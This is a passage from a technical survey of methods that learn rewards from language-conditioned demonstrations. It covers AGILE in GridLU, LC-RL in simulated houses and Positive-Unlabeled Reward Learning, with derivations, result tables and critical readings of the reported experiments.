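Later methods change the labels in other ways. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) treats the agent's experience as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) sorts the agent's episodes into successes and failures before training the discriminator, so it needs a signal that shows whether each episode succeeded.

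### Spatial relations on a small grid

Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in GridLU, a five-by-five grid world named after SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's language-understanding program from around 1970. The grid contains blocks in three shapes and three colors. The agent moves one cell at a time and can pick up, carry and put down a block. Both networks receive the scene as a 56-by-56-pixel image, with no list of objects or positions.

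The first task, GridLU-Relations, has 990 instructions. Of these, 150 concern the agent's position relative to a block, and 840 concern the position of one block relative to another, as in "put a red circle north from a blue square". Each scene includes a block that may have nothing to do with the instruction. By their own account, the researchers arbitrarily defined "north from" as the cell directly above, not anywhere higher up. AGILE had to infer this from the goal states.

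They also programmed a true reward for this task. AGILE never used this reward, but they used it to measure AGILE's success and to train comparison agents by ordinary reinforcement learning. These agents were oracles because they learned from an exact reward that a user of AGILE would not have.

With $\rho$ at 25%, AGILE ended 99.5% of episodes in a correct state. Plain A3C learned the task less easily, even though it trained on the true reward. A3C reached 99.9% when it also trained on reward prediction, in which the agent replays a sequence of past states and predicts whether a reward followed.

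Larger values of $\rho$ made AGILE learn faster at first, but its success rate began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. With $\rho$ at 25%, the success rate remained stable. The length of the episodes suggests why discarding so many states worked. An agent that completes the instruction on step 8 of 30 and then leaves the blocks alone spends 77% of the episode in goal states, and a $\rho$ of 25% discards about the same share of states.

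The researchers also compared the discriminator's rewards with the true rewards during training. At a $\rho$ of 25%, the discriminator's accuracy peaked at 99.5%. At larger values of $\rho$, accuracy rose faster at first and then fell, in line with the agent's success rate.

The discriminator's most common error was rewarding states that did not fulfill the instruction. This happened more often when $\rho$ was too large, possibly because once most of the supposed failures are successes, each batch has few real failures for the discriminator to learn from. The simple arithmetic predicts the opposite error, since an ideal discriminator trained on false negatives would withhold rewards from successes, but wrongly withheld rewards stayed below 3% throughout. The filter kept the reward accurate, but the example of the two outcomes explains only part of what went wrong without it.

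Unearned rewards were also common at the start, with a rate between 20% and 50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on $\rho$. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these rewards helped the agent by acting as a curriculum. An agent trained on the true reward gets nothing until it reaches a perfect result by chance, while AGILE's agent gets some early rewards for imperfect results, and fewer of these as the discriminator improves. This would explain how AGILE could learn faster than plain A3C with a less accurate reward. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the gain from reward prediction shows that an agent with the true reward can overcome the slow start by other means.

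### How much language and data AGILE needed

GridLU's instructions are written in a formal language rather than English. The one about the red circle reads "NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE)))". In most experiments, the policy and the discriminator were neural module networks, which combine smaller modules according to this structure. The output of the "circle" module goes into the "red" module, whose output goes into the "north from" module along with the output for the blue square. The discriminator therefore didn't have to learn how the words of an instruction fit together.

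To check how much this helped, the researchers replaced the module network with one that reads an instruction as a plain sequence of symbols. AGILE still reached 97.5%, and it trained almost as fast as an oracle with reward prediction and the same kind of network. It can therefore learn the structure of a small artificial language on its own. People's sentences vary far more than AGILE's instructions, which came from a preset grammar of templates, as Zhou and Small (2020) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*.

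AGILE also generalized to new instructions. The researchers trained it on 90% of the instructions and tested it on the other 10%, and it performed equally well on both. The held-out instructions combined familiar words in new ways. The language has only 12 words for shapes, colors, relations and the agent, so the networks saw each word many times in training. Some instructions also have the same meaning as others. For example, placing the agent east of a square is the same task as placing the square west of the agent, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The result shows that the discriminator had not simply memorized the instructions, but the experiment did not test words outside the training data.

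AGILE needed about 130,000 pairs of instructions and goal states to reach its best performance, or roughly 130 goal states for each of the 990 instructions, though with 8,000 pairs it already succeeded in more than half of the episodes. These results slightly overstate its performance, since they use the highest success rate at any point in training. The parser of Williams and colleagues had needed far fewer examples because its hand-written symbols already defined what a block or a color was, which AGILE had to learn from pixels. A program can quickly generate 130,000 goal states for a grid world, but collecting and labeling as many photographs of finished household tasks would be a large project.

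### Arrangements judged by people

In GridLU-Relations, the true reward was easy to program. The second task, GridLU-Arrangements, was meant to resemble situations in which nobody has programmed a reward. The agent had to arrange four blocks into a named form, such as a square, a line, a circle or a snake, anywhere on the grid and in any orientation. In half the episodes, the grid also held four blocks of a second color, and the instruction specified which color to use.

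The 36 instructions come in nine forms, each with no color or one of three. Together they have about 390 million correct final states, mostly because irrelevant details can vary. A square of four blocks fits in only 16 places on the grid, but it has more than 14 million goal states when counted with its three possible colors, the agent's 25 possible positions, the 5,985 ways to place the four other blocks and the two possible colors for those blocks. AGILE trained on 100,000 examples, about one in 3,900 of the correct final states, so its discriminator had to learn to ignore these details.

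The researchers did not program a reward even for testing. They trained AGILE with ten random seeds, chose the policy that earned the most reward from its own discriminator, and looked at the final states of 200 episodes to see whether the agent had built the right form. The agent succeeded in 58% of them. The success rate was 92% with four blocks on the grid and 24% with eight.

In the failed episodes with eight blocks, the agent tended to build toward the right form, but blocks of the other color got in its way and it could not recover. This suggests that the policy was more at fault than the reward. The evidence is weak, though, because the task has no true reward against which to measure the discriminator's accuracy, and no oracle to show how well an agent could do on a crowded grid. The 58% also comes from the best of ten runs, although the researchers chose that run without any outside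 measure of success, as someone using AGILE in practice would have to.

The task avoids a hand-written reward in a somewhat limited sense, because a program generated the examples by moving, rotating, reflecting and recoloring each form, and that program contained the definition of a "snake". Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that people could find or label suitable images instead. Their generator also drew goal states from the same distribution as the scenes in the agent's episodes, but real images might differ from what the agent sees. If every example of a set table came from a brightly lit photograph and every attempt by the robot from its own dim camera, the discriminator could tell the two apart by the lighting and never learn what a set table is. Bahdanau and colleagues name two such differences that future work would have to address, the expert's viewpoint and the visibility of the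 robot's own body.

### A frozen reward and immovable blocks

Bahdanau and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator remains useful when the policy no longer works. They trained AGILE on GridLU-Relations, then changed the physics of the grid so that red squares could not be moved. Almost every instruction was still achievable, but some now required different actions. To put a red square north of a blue circle, for example, the agent had to bring the circle to the square.

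On instructions that mention a red square, the trained policy's success rate fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the discriminator and continued training the policy in the changed grid, using no new examples and only the discriminator's output as the reward. Success rose to 69.3%.

The experiment shows that a learned reward can guide an agent to new ways of carrying out familiar instructions, but not why performance didn't recover further. The frozen discriminator had been trained on negative examples that the agent produced under the old physics, so it may have misjudged some results of the new behavior. The policy may also have been slow to unlearn its old behavior. Retraining a second agent on the true reward would have distinguished between these explanations.

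The experiment also doesn't compare how well a reward and a policy generalize. The policy scored 52% before practicing in the changed grid and 69.3% afterward. The improvement came from having a reward to practice on, which an agent trained by behavioral cloning alone would lack.

The change to the environment was also very small: one of the nine kinds of block became immovable. The grid, the images, the instructions and the meaning of success all stayed the same. A correct final state looked just as it had in training, so the discriminator was scoring familiar kinds of pictures. In the fruit-bowl argument for learning rewards, the detector has to recognize the bowl in a house it has never seen. The GridLU experiments did not test this. Fu and colleagues tested it in simulated houses, with AGILE as a baseline using the same $\rho$ of 25%. AGILE succeeded in 18% of the training tasks and 15%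 of the tasks in new houses.

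## Maximum-entropy reward learning for indoor navigation (2018–2019)

In those house tests, AGILE was a baseline for LC-RL (language-conditioned reward learning), which Fu and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2018 and described in full in *From Language to Goals* the next year. LC-RL looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable among all the things the agent could have done in the same house. It does not use a discriminator. At every training update, an exact planner with a map of the house computes how an ideal agent would behave under the current reward.

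### From a probability model to a gradient

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the probability model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to infer the preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from 100,000 miles of GPS records. Drivers make mistakes, so there may be no useful reward that makes every recorded trip optimal. Ziebart and colleagues assumed instead that a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Among the distributions over routes that match the average features of the recorded trips, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, this one has the highest entropy, so it favors no route more than the matching requires. On held-out trips, the model's most probable route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for the fastest route.

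The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole routes, while the Boltzmann demonstrator in the earlier symbolic systems chooses one action at a time, which gives different probabilities. If three equally good routes lead to the same place and two of them begin on the same road, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A driver who chooses at random between equally good roads at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

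In LC-RL, the reward also depends on the instruction $c$. If $R_\theta(\tau, c)$ is the discounted total reward of trajectory $\tau$, the model is

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid c) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau, c)}{Z_\theta(c)}, \qquad Z_\theta(c) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp R_\theta(\tau', c),$$

where the sum covers every trajectory possible in that house. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the log-probability of the demonstrations, $R_\theta(\tau,c) - \log Z_\theta(c)$. The gradient of the second term is

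$$\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta(c) = \sum_{\tau'} \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau', c)}{Z_\theta(c)}\, \nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau', c) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau', c)\big].$$

The gradient for one demonstration is therefore $\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau,c)$ minus the average of the same quantity over the model's own trajectories. A total reward is a sum over steps, so the terms can be regrouped by state and action:

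$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a) - \rho^*_\theta(s,a)\big)\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a,c).$$

Here $\rho^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)$ is how often the demonstrations visit a state-action pair, and $\rho^*_\theta(s,a)$ is how often the optimal policy for the current reward visits it, with later visits counting for less. The optimal policy here maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, so it favors better actions without always taking the best one. The update raises the reward for pairs that the demonstrations visit more often than this policy does and lowers it for pairs that the policy visits more often.

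The formula for whole trajectories is exact only if actions have deterministic outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a shortcut leads to a reward of 1 half the time and a penalty of 100 the other half. A careless extension of the formula treats the good outcome as something the agent can choose at a small loss, so it can predict that the agent will take the shortcut. LC-RL uses maximum causal entropy IRL, a variant that lets the agent randomize its actions but not choose their random outcomes. The gradient has the same form.

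### One update in the corridor

The two-door corridor can show the arithmetic if the agent makes only one choice, to walk to the red door or to the blue one, and receives a reward on arrival. The instruction is "go to the red door", and the demonstrator always obeys it. The model's probability of choosing red is

$$p(\text{red}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{red}}}}{e^{r_{\text{red}}} + e^{r_{\text{blue}}}}.$$

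With both rewards at zero, the policy goes to each door half the time. The demonstrator visits the red door once per episode, so the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for the red door's reward and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the blue door's. A step size of 2 moves the rewards to +1 and −1, and the probability of choosing red rises to 88%.

| Updates so far | Reward at red door | Reward at blue door | Probability of red | Next gradient (red, blue) |
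|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | +0.50, −0.50 |
| 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 88% | +0.12, −0.12 |
| 2 | +1.24 | −1.24 | 92% | +0.08, −0.08 |

A constant reward would make both doors equally likely, which does not match the demonstrations, so this procedure rules it out. The procedure still cannot recover the true reward exactly, because adding 5 to both rewards would leave every probability unchanged. Like the margin method, it learns a reward that penalizes the blue door. Because this demonstrator never errs, the gradient never quite reaches zero, so the rewards keep growing as long as training continues.

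For "go to the blue door", the signs are reversed. If the reward network ignored the instruction, the two gradients for the red door, +0.5 and −0.5, would cancel. The network can make the demonstrations more probable only by using the words, so LC-RL does not require mismatched instructions to make it use them.

### The planner as the source of failures

In LC-RL, the planner produces the behavior that the reward is trained to score lower. At each update, the planner finds the best policy for the current reward, and the gradient subtracts that policy's visits. If the reward wrongly favors the kitchen, the policy goes there but the demonstrator doesn't, so the update lowers the kitchen's reward.

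AGILE's loss treats every success by the agent as a failure, so it needs a filter. In LC-RL, the policy's visits to the goal also lower the goal's reward, but the demonstrator's visits raise it. These effects cancel when the policy reaches the goal as often as the demonstrator does, so the reward stops changing. LC-RL has no cutoff for when a state stops earning a reward and no proportion of negative examples to tune.

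Computing the visits takes two passes over the map. In the notation of this method, $o(s)$ is what the agent observes in state $s$, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The first pass repeats these two equations until the values settle:

$$Q(s,a) = r_\theta(o(s),a,c) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

The policy is then $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$. The second pass puts the agent at its starting point and moves its probability through the house one step at a time:

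$$\rho_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} \rho_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a).$$

Listing every trajectory is infeasible because four actions over 30 steps allow more than $10^{18}$ sequences. The two passes avoid this by going through the states of the house repeatedly. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) had already connected this calculation to a neural network by treating the difference in visits at each state as an error signal and backpropagating it through the network.

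Both passes use $T$, so training requires a map that gives the result of every action in every position. Fu and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because people can map a training site in advance, much as they would prepare a laboratory for a robot. The reward network takes only the agent's observations and the instruction as input, not a position on the map, so it can score a view in a house that nobody has mapped.

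The planner also limits the size of the problem. Gleave and Toyer point out that the policy's visits are the slower half of the gradient to compute, because planning has to start again whenever the reward changes. Fu and colleagues kept this manageable by dividing each house into a grid. Even then, most of the computing time went into running the reward network on every view in the house. Many of those views are identical, since moving a cup from the kitchen to the bathroom doesn't change the views in the living room. Storing the results for repeated views made this part 10 to 100 times faster. *Masked IRL*, a later method that uses LC-RL as a baseline, replaces the planner with an estimate from sampled trajectories.

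### Combining the picture and the words

At each position, the reward network receives four small images, facing north, south, east and west. Each image has 61 channels, one for each class of object, and each channel marks the pixels that belong to its class, such as table or cup. The simulator supplies these labels without error, so the network doesn't have to learn what a cup looks like in different lights or from different manufacturers. A real robot would need a separate vision system to produce these labels, and that system would make mistakes.

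The same convolutional network processes all four images. Its last step, global max pooling, keeps only the strongest response of each of its 32 filters and discards where in the image it occurred. This suits a reward such as "the fruit bowl is in view", which doesn't depend on the bowl's position in the image. The network adds the results for the four directions to get one vector of 32 numbers, $e_{\text{image}}$.

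An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one word at a time, turns the command into another vector of 32 numbers. The reward is

$$r = \mathrm{FC}\big(e_{\text{image}} \odot e_{\text{language}}\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number and FC is a small fully connected network with a single output. If one filter responds to bowls, the words "fruit bowl" can give its response a large weight and the word "laptop" can give it a weight near zero.

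Pooling seems to have mattered more than multiplication. In a comparison of architectures, success on the training tasks was 67.3% with pooling and multiplication, and 65.8% when the network concatenated the two vectors instead of multiplying them. Replacing the pooling with a fully connected layer reduced success to 53.1%. Fu and colleagues also report results on new tasks for some of these architectures and mention no separate validation set, so the choice of architecture may have slightly raised the final scores on new tasks. The comparison doesn't include the new houses.

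### Tasks in simulated houses

The houses came from SUNCG, a collection of 45,622 indoor scenes that Song, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Semantic Scene Completion from a Single Depth Image* (2016). People designed the scenes on Planner5D, an online interior design site, so the layouts resemble real homes. According to the survey *3D Semantic Scene Completion* (2021), SUNCG is no longer available because of copyright infringement, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

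Fu and colleagues created 1,413 tasks from 76 house layouts and 14 objects. In the 697 navigation tasks, the agent had to go to an object or a room. In the other 716, it had to pick up an object and put it down somewhere else. It could step forward, turn left, turn right or interact with an object within one meter, and it had 30 steps to finish. Each task had only one movable object, which could be in one of two places or carried by the agent, so the planner had three times as many states as in plain navigation.

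A program generated the commands from two templates, "go to X" and "move X to Y". Like AGILE's instructions, they lacked the variety of real requests, though the paper's abstract calls them natural language commands. Some were still ambiguous. In a house with two beds, the agent couldn't tell which one "the bed" meant and couldn't ask.

The researchers also generated the demonstrations artificially. For each of the 1,004 training tasks, they computed the optimal policy for the true reward and sampled ten trajectories from it, which gave LC-RL about 10,000 demonstrations without any human error. They divided the remaining tasks into two test sets, neither of which included unfamiliar words. The 236 "new tasks" took place in the training houses but combined objects and locations in new ways. The 173 tasks in "new houses" used familiar kinds of objects in layouts not seen in training.

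### Results with a map of the house

For the main results, the learned reward and a map of the test house went into an exact planner, which computed the best policy for that reward. Fu and colleagues compared LC-RL with four alternatives:

- The cloned policy had nearly the same architecture as the reward network, with two extra inputs for the agent's orientation and whether it was holding the object. It trained on the exact action probabilities of the optimal policy, which is more information than ten sampled trajectories.
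- AGILE trained its discriminator against a policy that learned by trial and error.
- A version of GAIL replaced that trial and error with an exact planner.
- Reward regression trained the reward network directly on the true reward, which makes it an oracle.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
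|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL with exact planner | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward regression (oracle) | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The comparison between LC-RL and GAIL is the most informative about the rewards themselves, because both methods had an exact planner in training. They performed equally well on the training tasks and almost equally well on new tasks. In new houses, LC-RL led by 8 points, which is consistent with the concern that a GAIL discriminator is not necessarily a reusable reward.

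The size of that lead is uncertain. The paper gives separate scores for the two types of task, and these are inconsistent with the totals if every method faced the same mix of tasks. In new houses, LC-RL scored 32.1% on moving objects and 39.4% on navigation, so its total implies that about 41% of the tasks involved moving objects. GAIL scored 23.5% and 35.4%, and its total implies about 60%. With an equal mix for both methods, LC-RL's lead would shrink to about 6 points. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across the three runs.

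The oracle used the same network, images and houses as LC-RL but trained on the true reward, and it scored 65.7% in new houses. This suggests that inferring the reward from demonstrations accounted for about 29 of the 64 percentage points that LC-RL missed there. The rest reflect other difficulties, such as ambiguous commands and the small number of houses from which to learn what a goal looks like.

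AGILE's low score is weaker evidence against discriminators. It completed none of the tasks that involved moving objects, and Fu and colleagues attributed this to learning by trial and error during training, since GAIL did far better with the planner. They also used the same filter setting as in GridLU, which may not have suited the houses. On navigation alone, AGILE reached 30.6% in new houses, well above the cloned policy's 17.2%.

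In tasks that involved moving an object, LC-RL's rewards were often mistakenly given when the agent reached the destination, before it had put the object down. For "move the pan to the living room", the agent could then get the reward by standing in the living room while holding the pan. This may be because the reward network, unlike the cloned policy, had no input for whether the agent was holding something, and had to infer this from whether the pan was visible in four small images.

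Fu and colleagues write that this error made performance on these tasks much lower than on navigation. Their figures only partly support this. LC-RL scored lower on moving objects than on navigation in the training tasks (63.8% against 69.7%) and in new houses, but it scored higher on new tasks in familiar houses (56.7% against 47.8%).

### Why the cloned policy did so badly

The two agents had very different information about the new house, so the gap between LC-RL's 36.4% and cloning's 8.5% is weaker evidence than it looks that rewards transfer better than policies. The planner had a map of the house and the reward network's score for every position, including rooms far from the starting point. The cloned policy had only the current view, so if the cup was in another room, nothing in its inputs indicated which way to turn.

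Cloning was also weak in the training houses, where it completed only 40.3% of the tasks, so poor transfer alone can't explain a gap in new houses. Fu and colleagues suspect that learning across many houses is especially hard for a policy when the commands contain no directions.

The choice of demonstrator probably made this worse. An optimal planner has the map, so it walks straight to a cup it cannot see. A person without a map would look into rooms and turn back, and a policy needs to copy this searching in an unfamiliar house. In *PIRLNav*, Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) compared human searches with shortest paths as demonstrations for finding objects in scanned homes. Policies cloned from 77,000 human searches succeeded in 64.1% of trials in new homes, while those cloned from 240,000 shortest paths succeeded in 6.4%. The latter is close to the result of Fu and colleagues, although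 the task and the houses were different.

Shortest paths can be good examples to clone. Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *SPOC*, cloned them in about 200,000 computer-generated houses, using a policy with a memory of its past observations and much stronger image networks. The policy averaged 49.9% over four tasks in unseen simulated houses, including finding and fetching objects, and beat agents trained by reinforcement learning by almost 30 points. It also explored rooms and retraced its steps, although none of the demonstrations for finding objects did so. The 8.5% came from a policy without memory that trained on fewer than 76 houses, so it is little evidence of how far cloning can go with more data and a better architecture.

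### Practice in place of a map

Without a map, a robot has to practice in the new house. Fu and colleagues tested this case by freezing the reward and using it to train a new agent with DQN (a deep Q-network), an algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The agent's inputs were its position, its orientation and whether it was holding the object. Because the same position means different things in different houses, what the agent learned applied only to the house it practiced in.

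Its results were far below the planner's:

| Reward and method of finding a policy | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL, exact planner | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| LC-RL, DQN with shaping | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| LC-RL, DQN alone | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Regression, exact planner | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| Regression, DQN with shaping | 54.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 |
| Regression, DQN alone | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

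DQN alone reached 8.0% in new houses, no better than the cloned policy's 8.5%, although the cloned policy had never practiced there. In the training houses, DQN also reached 8.0%, while the cloned policy reached 40.3%. DQN's low score there shows that unfamiliar surroundings were not the main problem, since the frozen reward was just as hard for it to use in the houses where LC-RL had learned that reward.

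Two problems contributed to this, and the regression results help separate them. The first is exploration. DQN explored by occasionally choosing a random action, and a random sequence almost never completes a task. If a task needs ten particular actions in a row, choosing randomly among four actions produces them about once in a million attempts. Most houses allow more than one route, but the agent still rarely discovers that the goal carries a large reward. Exploration alone could explain scores this low, because DQN reached only 9.2% on the regression reward, while a planner reached 65.7% with the same reward. Zhou and Small likewise interpret the drop from planner to DQN as a sign that learning needs too many samples in this setting.

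To make exploration easier, Fu and colleagues added a shaping term, an extra reward for moving to a more promising state:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For $\Phi$ they used the optimal value function, which is the return an ideal agent would get from each state. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$. Five steps from the goal, the value is 9.61. A step closer leads to a state with value 9.70, so the shaping term is 0.99 × 9.70 − 9.61, or about zero. A step away leads to a state with value 9.51, so the term is −0.19. The agent now gets feedback on every step instead of only when it happens to reach the goal.

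With this help, DQN reached 57.5% on the regression reward, close to the planner's result, but only 14.9% on LC-RL's reward. So LC-RL had a second problem, which Fu and colleagues attribute to noise. Their project page shows the reward learned for moving a fruit bowl to the bathroom. It is highest in the bathroom once the bowl is there, but it also has small peaks elsewhere, including around the bowl's original position. Rewards from regression have fewer of these peaks.

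Small peaks in the reward do little harm to a planner. Suppose a spot beside a window gives a reward of 0.1 per step and the goal gives 10. Standing at the window for all 30 steps yields a discounted total of about 2.6, while reaching the goal on step 10 yields about 9.1. The planner computes both totals and goes to the goal. An agent that has never reached the goal can learn only from the window's reward, so it may settle there.

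Training probably leaves such peaks in place because the gradient changes the reward only where the policy's visits differ from the demonstrator's. Once the goal's reward is large enough, the planner's policy seldom stops at the window. The demonstrator seldom stops there either, so the difference in visits is close to zero and the peak remains.

A similar failure occurs in rewards learned from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, simulated such preferences, froze the learned rewards and trained new agents on them. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, training the original agent longer between rounds of data collection improved its performance but worsened that of the new agents. The researchers suspect that the comparisons came to cover mostly good behavior, which left little guidance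 for an agent still learning the task. LC-RL's planner may create the same gap in coverage, since it always computes the best behavior under the current reward and never produces the mistakes of an agent still learning.

The 14.9% score doesn't apply to a robot without a map, because computing the optimal value function requires one. An agent with that function also hardly needs a reward, since the function already indicates which way to go. Fu and colleagues point out that the shaping term needs the map, and they include the term only to show how hard exploration is. They don't say whether they calculated the value function from the true reward or the learned one. If they used the true reward, the agent also received information about the correct goal that LC-RL had not supplied.

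### What the reward contributed

With a map, a planner using LC-RL's reward completed more than a third of the tasks in houses absent from training. The planner had access to the command only through the reward, so these successes depended on the network recognizing the right object or room in new surroundings. The reward therefore transferred, though less well than the oracle's. The route came from the planner and the map, so measuring the advantage of a reward over a policy would have required a policy with the same map, for example one that used the command to choose a destination and left the route to the planner.

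Many indoor robots build maps of the places they work in, and the planner's 36.4% is the more relevant figure for them. Such a robot would also need a view from every position it might plan through, because the reward depends on what is visible there. For a robot without a map, the experiment gives no evidence that learning a reward works better than copying the demonstrator.

Fu and colleagues expected better exploration to close the gap. One way to improve exploration is to start reinforcement learning from a cloned policy, which already succeeds often enough to learn from. Ramrakhya and colleagues cloned a policy from 20,000 human searches, and it found the object in 52.0% of trials. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for success then raised this to 61.9%, while the same reward failed when training began from scratch. However, they used the true reward, which lacks the small peaks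 that mislead an agent trained on LC-RL's learned reward.

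## Where examples of failure come from (2019–2020)

LC-RL did not need negative examples because its planner used a map to compute what else the agent might have done. A method without a map needs another source of failure examples. The table lists four sources that researchers were using by 2020, each with an example from the two-door corridor.

| Source of negative examples | Example in the corridor | Error it invites |
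|---|---|---|
| The agent's own attempts | The agent's walk after the instruction "go to the red door", paired with that instruction | Some attempts succeed, and the reward model learns to score them low |
| Demonstrations with mismatched instructions | The demonstrator's walk to the red door, paired with "go to the blue door" | The reward model never sees the agent's behavior and may give high scores to things no demonstrator does |
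| The agent's attempts with mismatched instructions | The agent's walk to the red door, paired with "go to the blue door" | If the scene has no blue door, the first image already gives the mismatch away, whatever the agent does |
| Unfinished pieces of demonstrations | The demonstrator's first step toward the red door, paired with "go to the red door" | Every piece heads for the right goal, so the reward model never sees a wrong one |

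GAIL and AGILE use the agent's own attempts. The early video frames that Tung and colleagues used are unfinished pieces of demonstrations.

### Treating the agent's attempts as a mixture

AGILE's filter discards the attempts that look most like successes. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, by Xu and Denil, keeps all the attempts but does not label them as failures. Its discriminator trains on the demonstrations, which are all successes, and on the agent's data, which is treated as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. The discriminator is therefore trained to separate success from failure rather than the expert from the agent.

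Since nobody has sorted the agent's data, the method estimates the failures' part of the loss by subtraction. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the agent's data. The average penalty for giving that data high scores then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[-\log(1-D)] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{successes}}[-\log(1-D)] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}[-\log(1-D)].$$

If the agent's successes look like the demonstrations, the demonstrations can stand in for them. Subtracting their part leaves an estimate of the penalty on failures alone, and the complete loss becomes

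$$L_D = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log D] + \max\Big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log(1-D)]\Big).$$

The first two terms match those in AGILE's loss, except that the first is weighted by $\eta$. The subtracted term is new and cancels the penalty on the agent's successful states.

The maximum guards against overfitting, which can make the estimated penalty on failures negative even though the true penalty cannot be. A large network may memorize the demonstrations and give them scores close to 1, which makes the subtracted term very large. When the estimate falls below zero, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to raise it. The general form of the method allows some slack below zero, but Xu and Denil set this slack to zero in their imitation experiments.

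The assumed share $\eta$ determines how much of the penalty the method cancels. Suppose 60 of the agent's 100 attempts succeed and look just like the demonstrations. An ideal plain discriminator would give these successes a score of 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.63. With the corrected loss, the ideal score is $\eta/0.6$ for any $\eta$ up to 0.6. The correct value of 0.6 gives a score of 1, but an $\eta$ of 0.3 gives 0.5, which is lower than with no correction. If $\eta$ is above 0.6, the method cancels too much and the estimated penalty can fall below zero. The steps that raise it again also raise the scores of failures.

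Xu and Denil observed both errors when a simulated robot arm learned to lift a toy banana. The discriminator leaned toward classifying everything as a failure when $\eta$ was low and classified everything as a success when it was high. An $\eta$ of 0.5 produced the best policy. They used 0.25 for a walking task and 0.7 for stacking one cube on another, and found these values by search. Searching for $\eta$ has the same drawback as tuning AGILE's $\rho$. In addition, $\eta$ stays fixed while the true share of successes rises during training.

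The demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward, with 50 trajectories each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. The discriminator judged camera images, while the policy received the objects' positions directly, so that the experiment would mainly test the reward. On walking, every version of GAIL came close to the expert. On lifting, the original version failed because its discriminator overfitted from the start. Randomly flipping, cropping and recoloring the discriminator's images improved GAIL, but a policy trained with the corrected loss and the same image changes learned faster and came close to the expert. On stacking, the corrected loss produced much better results than GAIL but fell short of the expert.

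A test with held-out demonstrations shows that GAIL went wrong because its discriminator memorized particular recordings. As training on the lifting task went on, the discriminator still classified the demonstrations it had trained on as successes, but it did so for fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. The discriminator with the corrected loss classified all the demonstrations in both sets as successes and still rejected a separate set of failures.

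The corrected loss also outperformed GAIL when the demonstrations and the agent's attempts looked slightly different. Xu and Denil recorded demonstrations of lifting in scenes that also contained cubes, then had the agent practice in scenes with longer blocks in their place. A discriminator could tell demonstrations from attempts by these irrelevant objects.

The first version of *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* claimed that the new loss largely eliminated overfitting, but the 2020 conference version reports that performance on the robot-arm tasks eventually levels off and declines. Xu and Denil suspect that the guarantees for a fixed dataset with a known $\eta$ don't carry over to data that change as the agent learns.

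None of these tasks involved instructions, and later work has also mostly applied the idea to other problems. For example, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) infers which states are forbidden. It treats demonstrated states as permitted, and states from the policy's high-reward trajectories as a mix of permitted and forbidden states. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) uses the idea to learn skills from a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality that is easier to collect.

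### Three language tasks in BabyAI

Another way to avoid false negatives is to use instructions, because a success at one instruction is usually a failure at another. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues tested this idea in BabyAI, a simulated grid of colored objects (*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, 2020).

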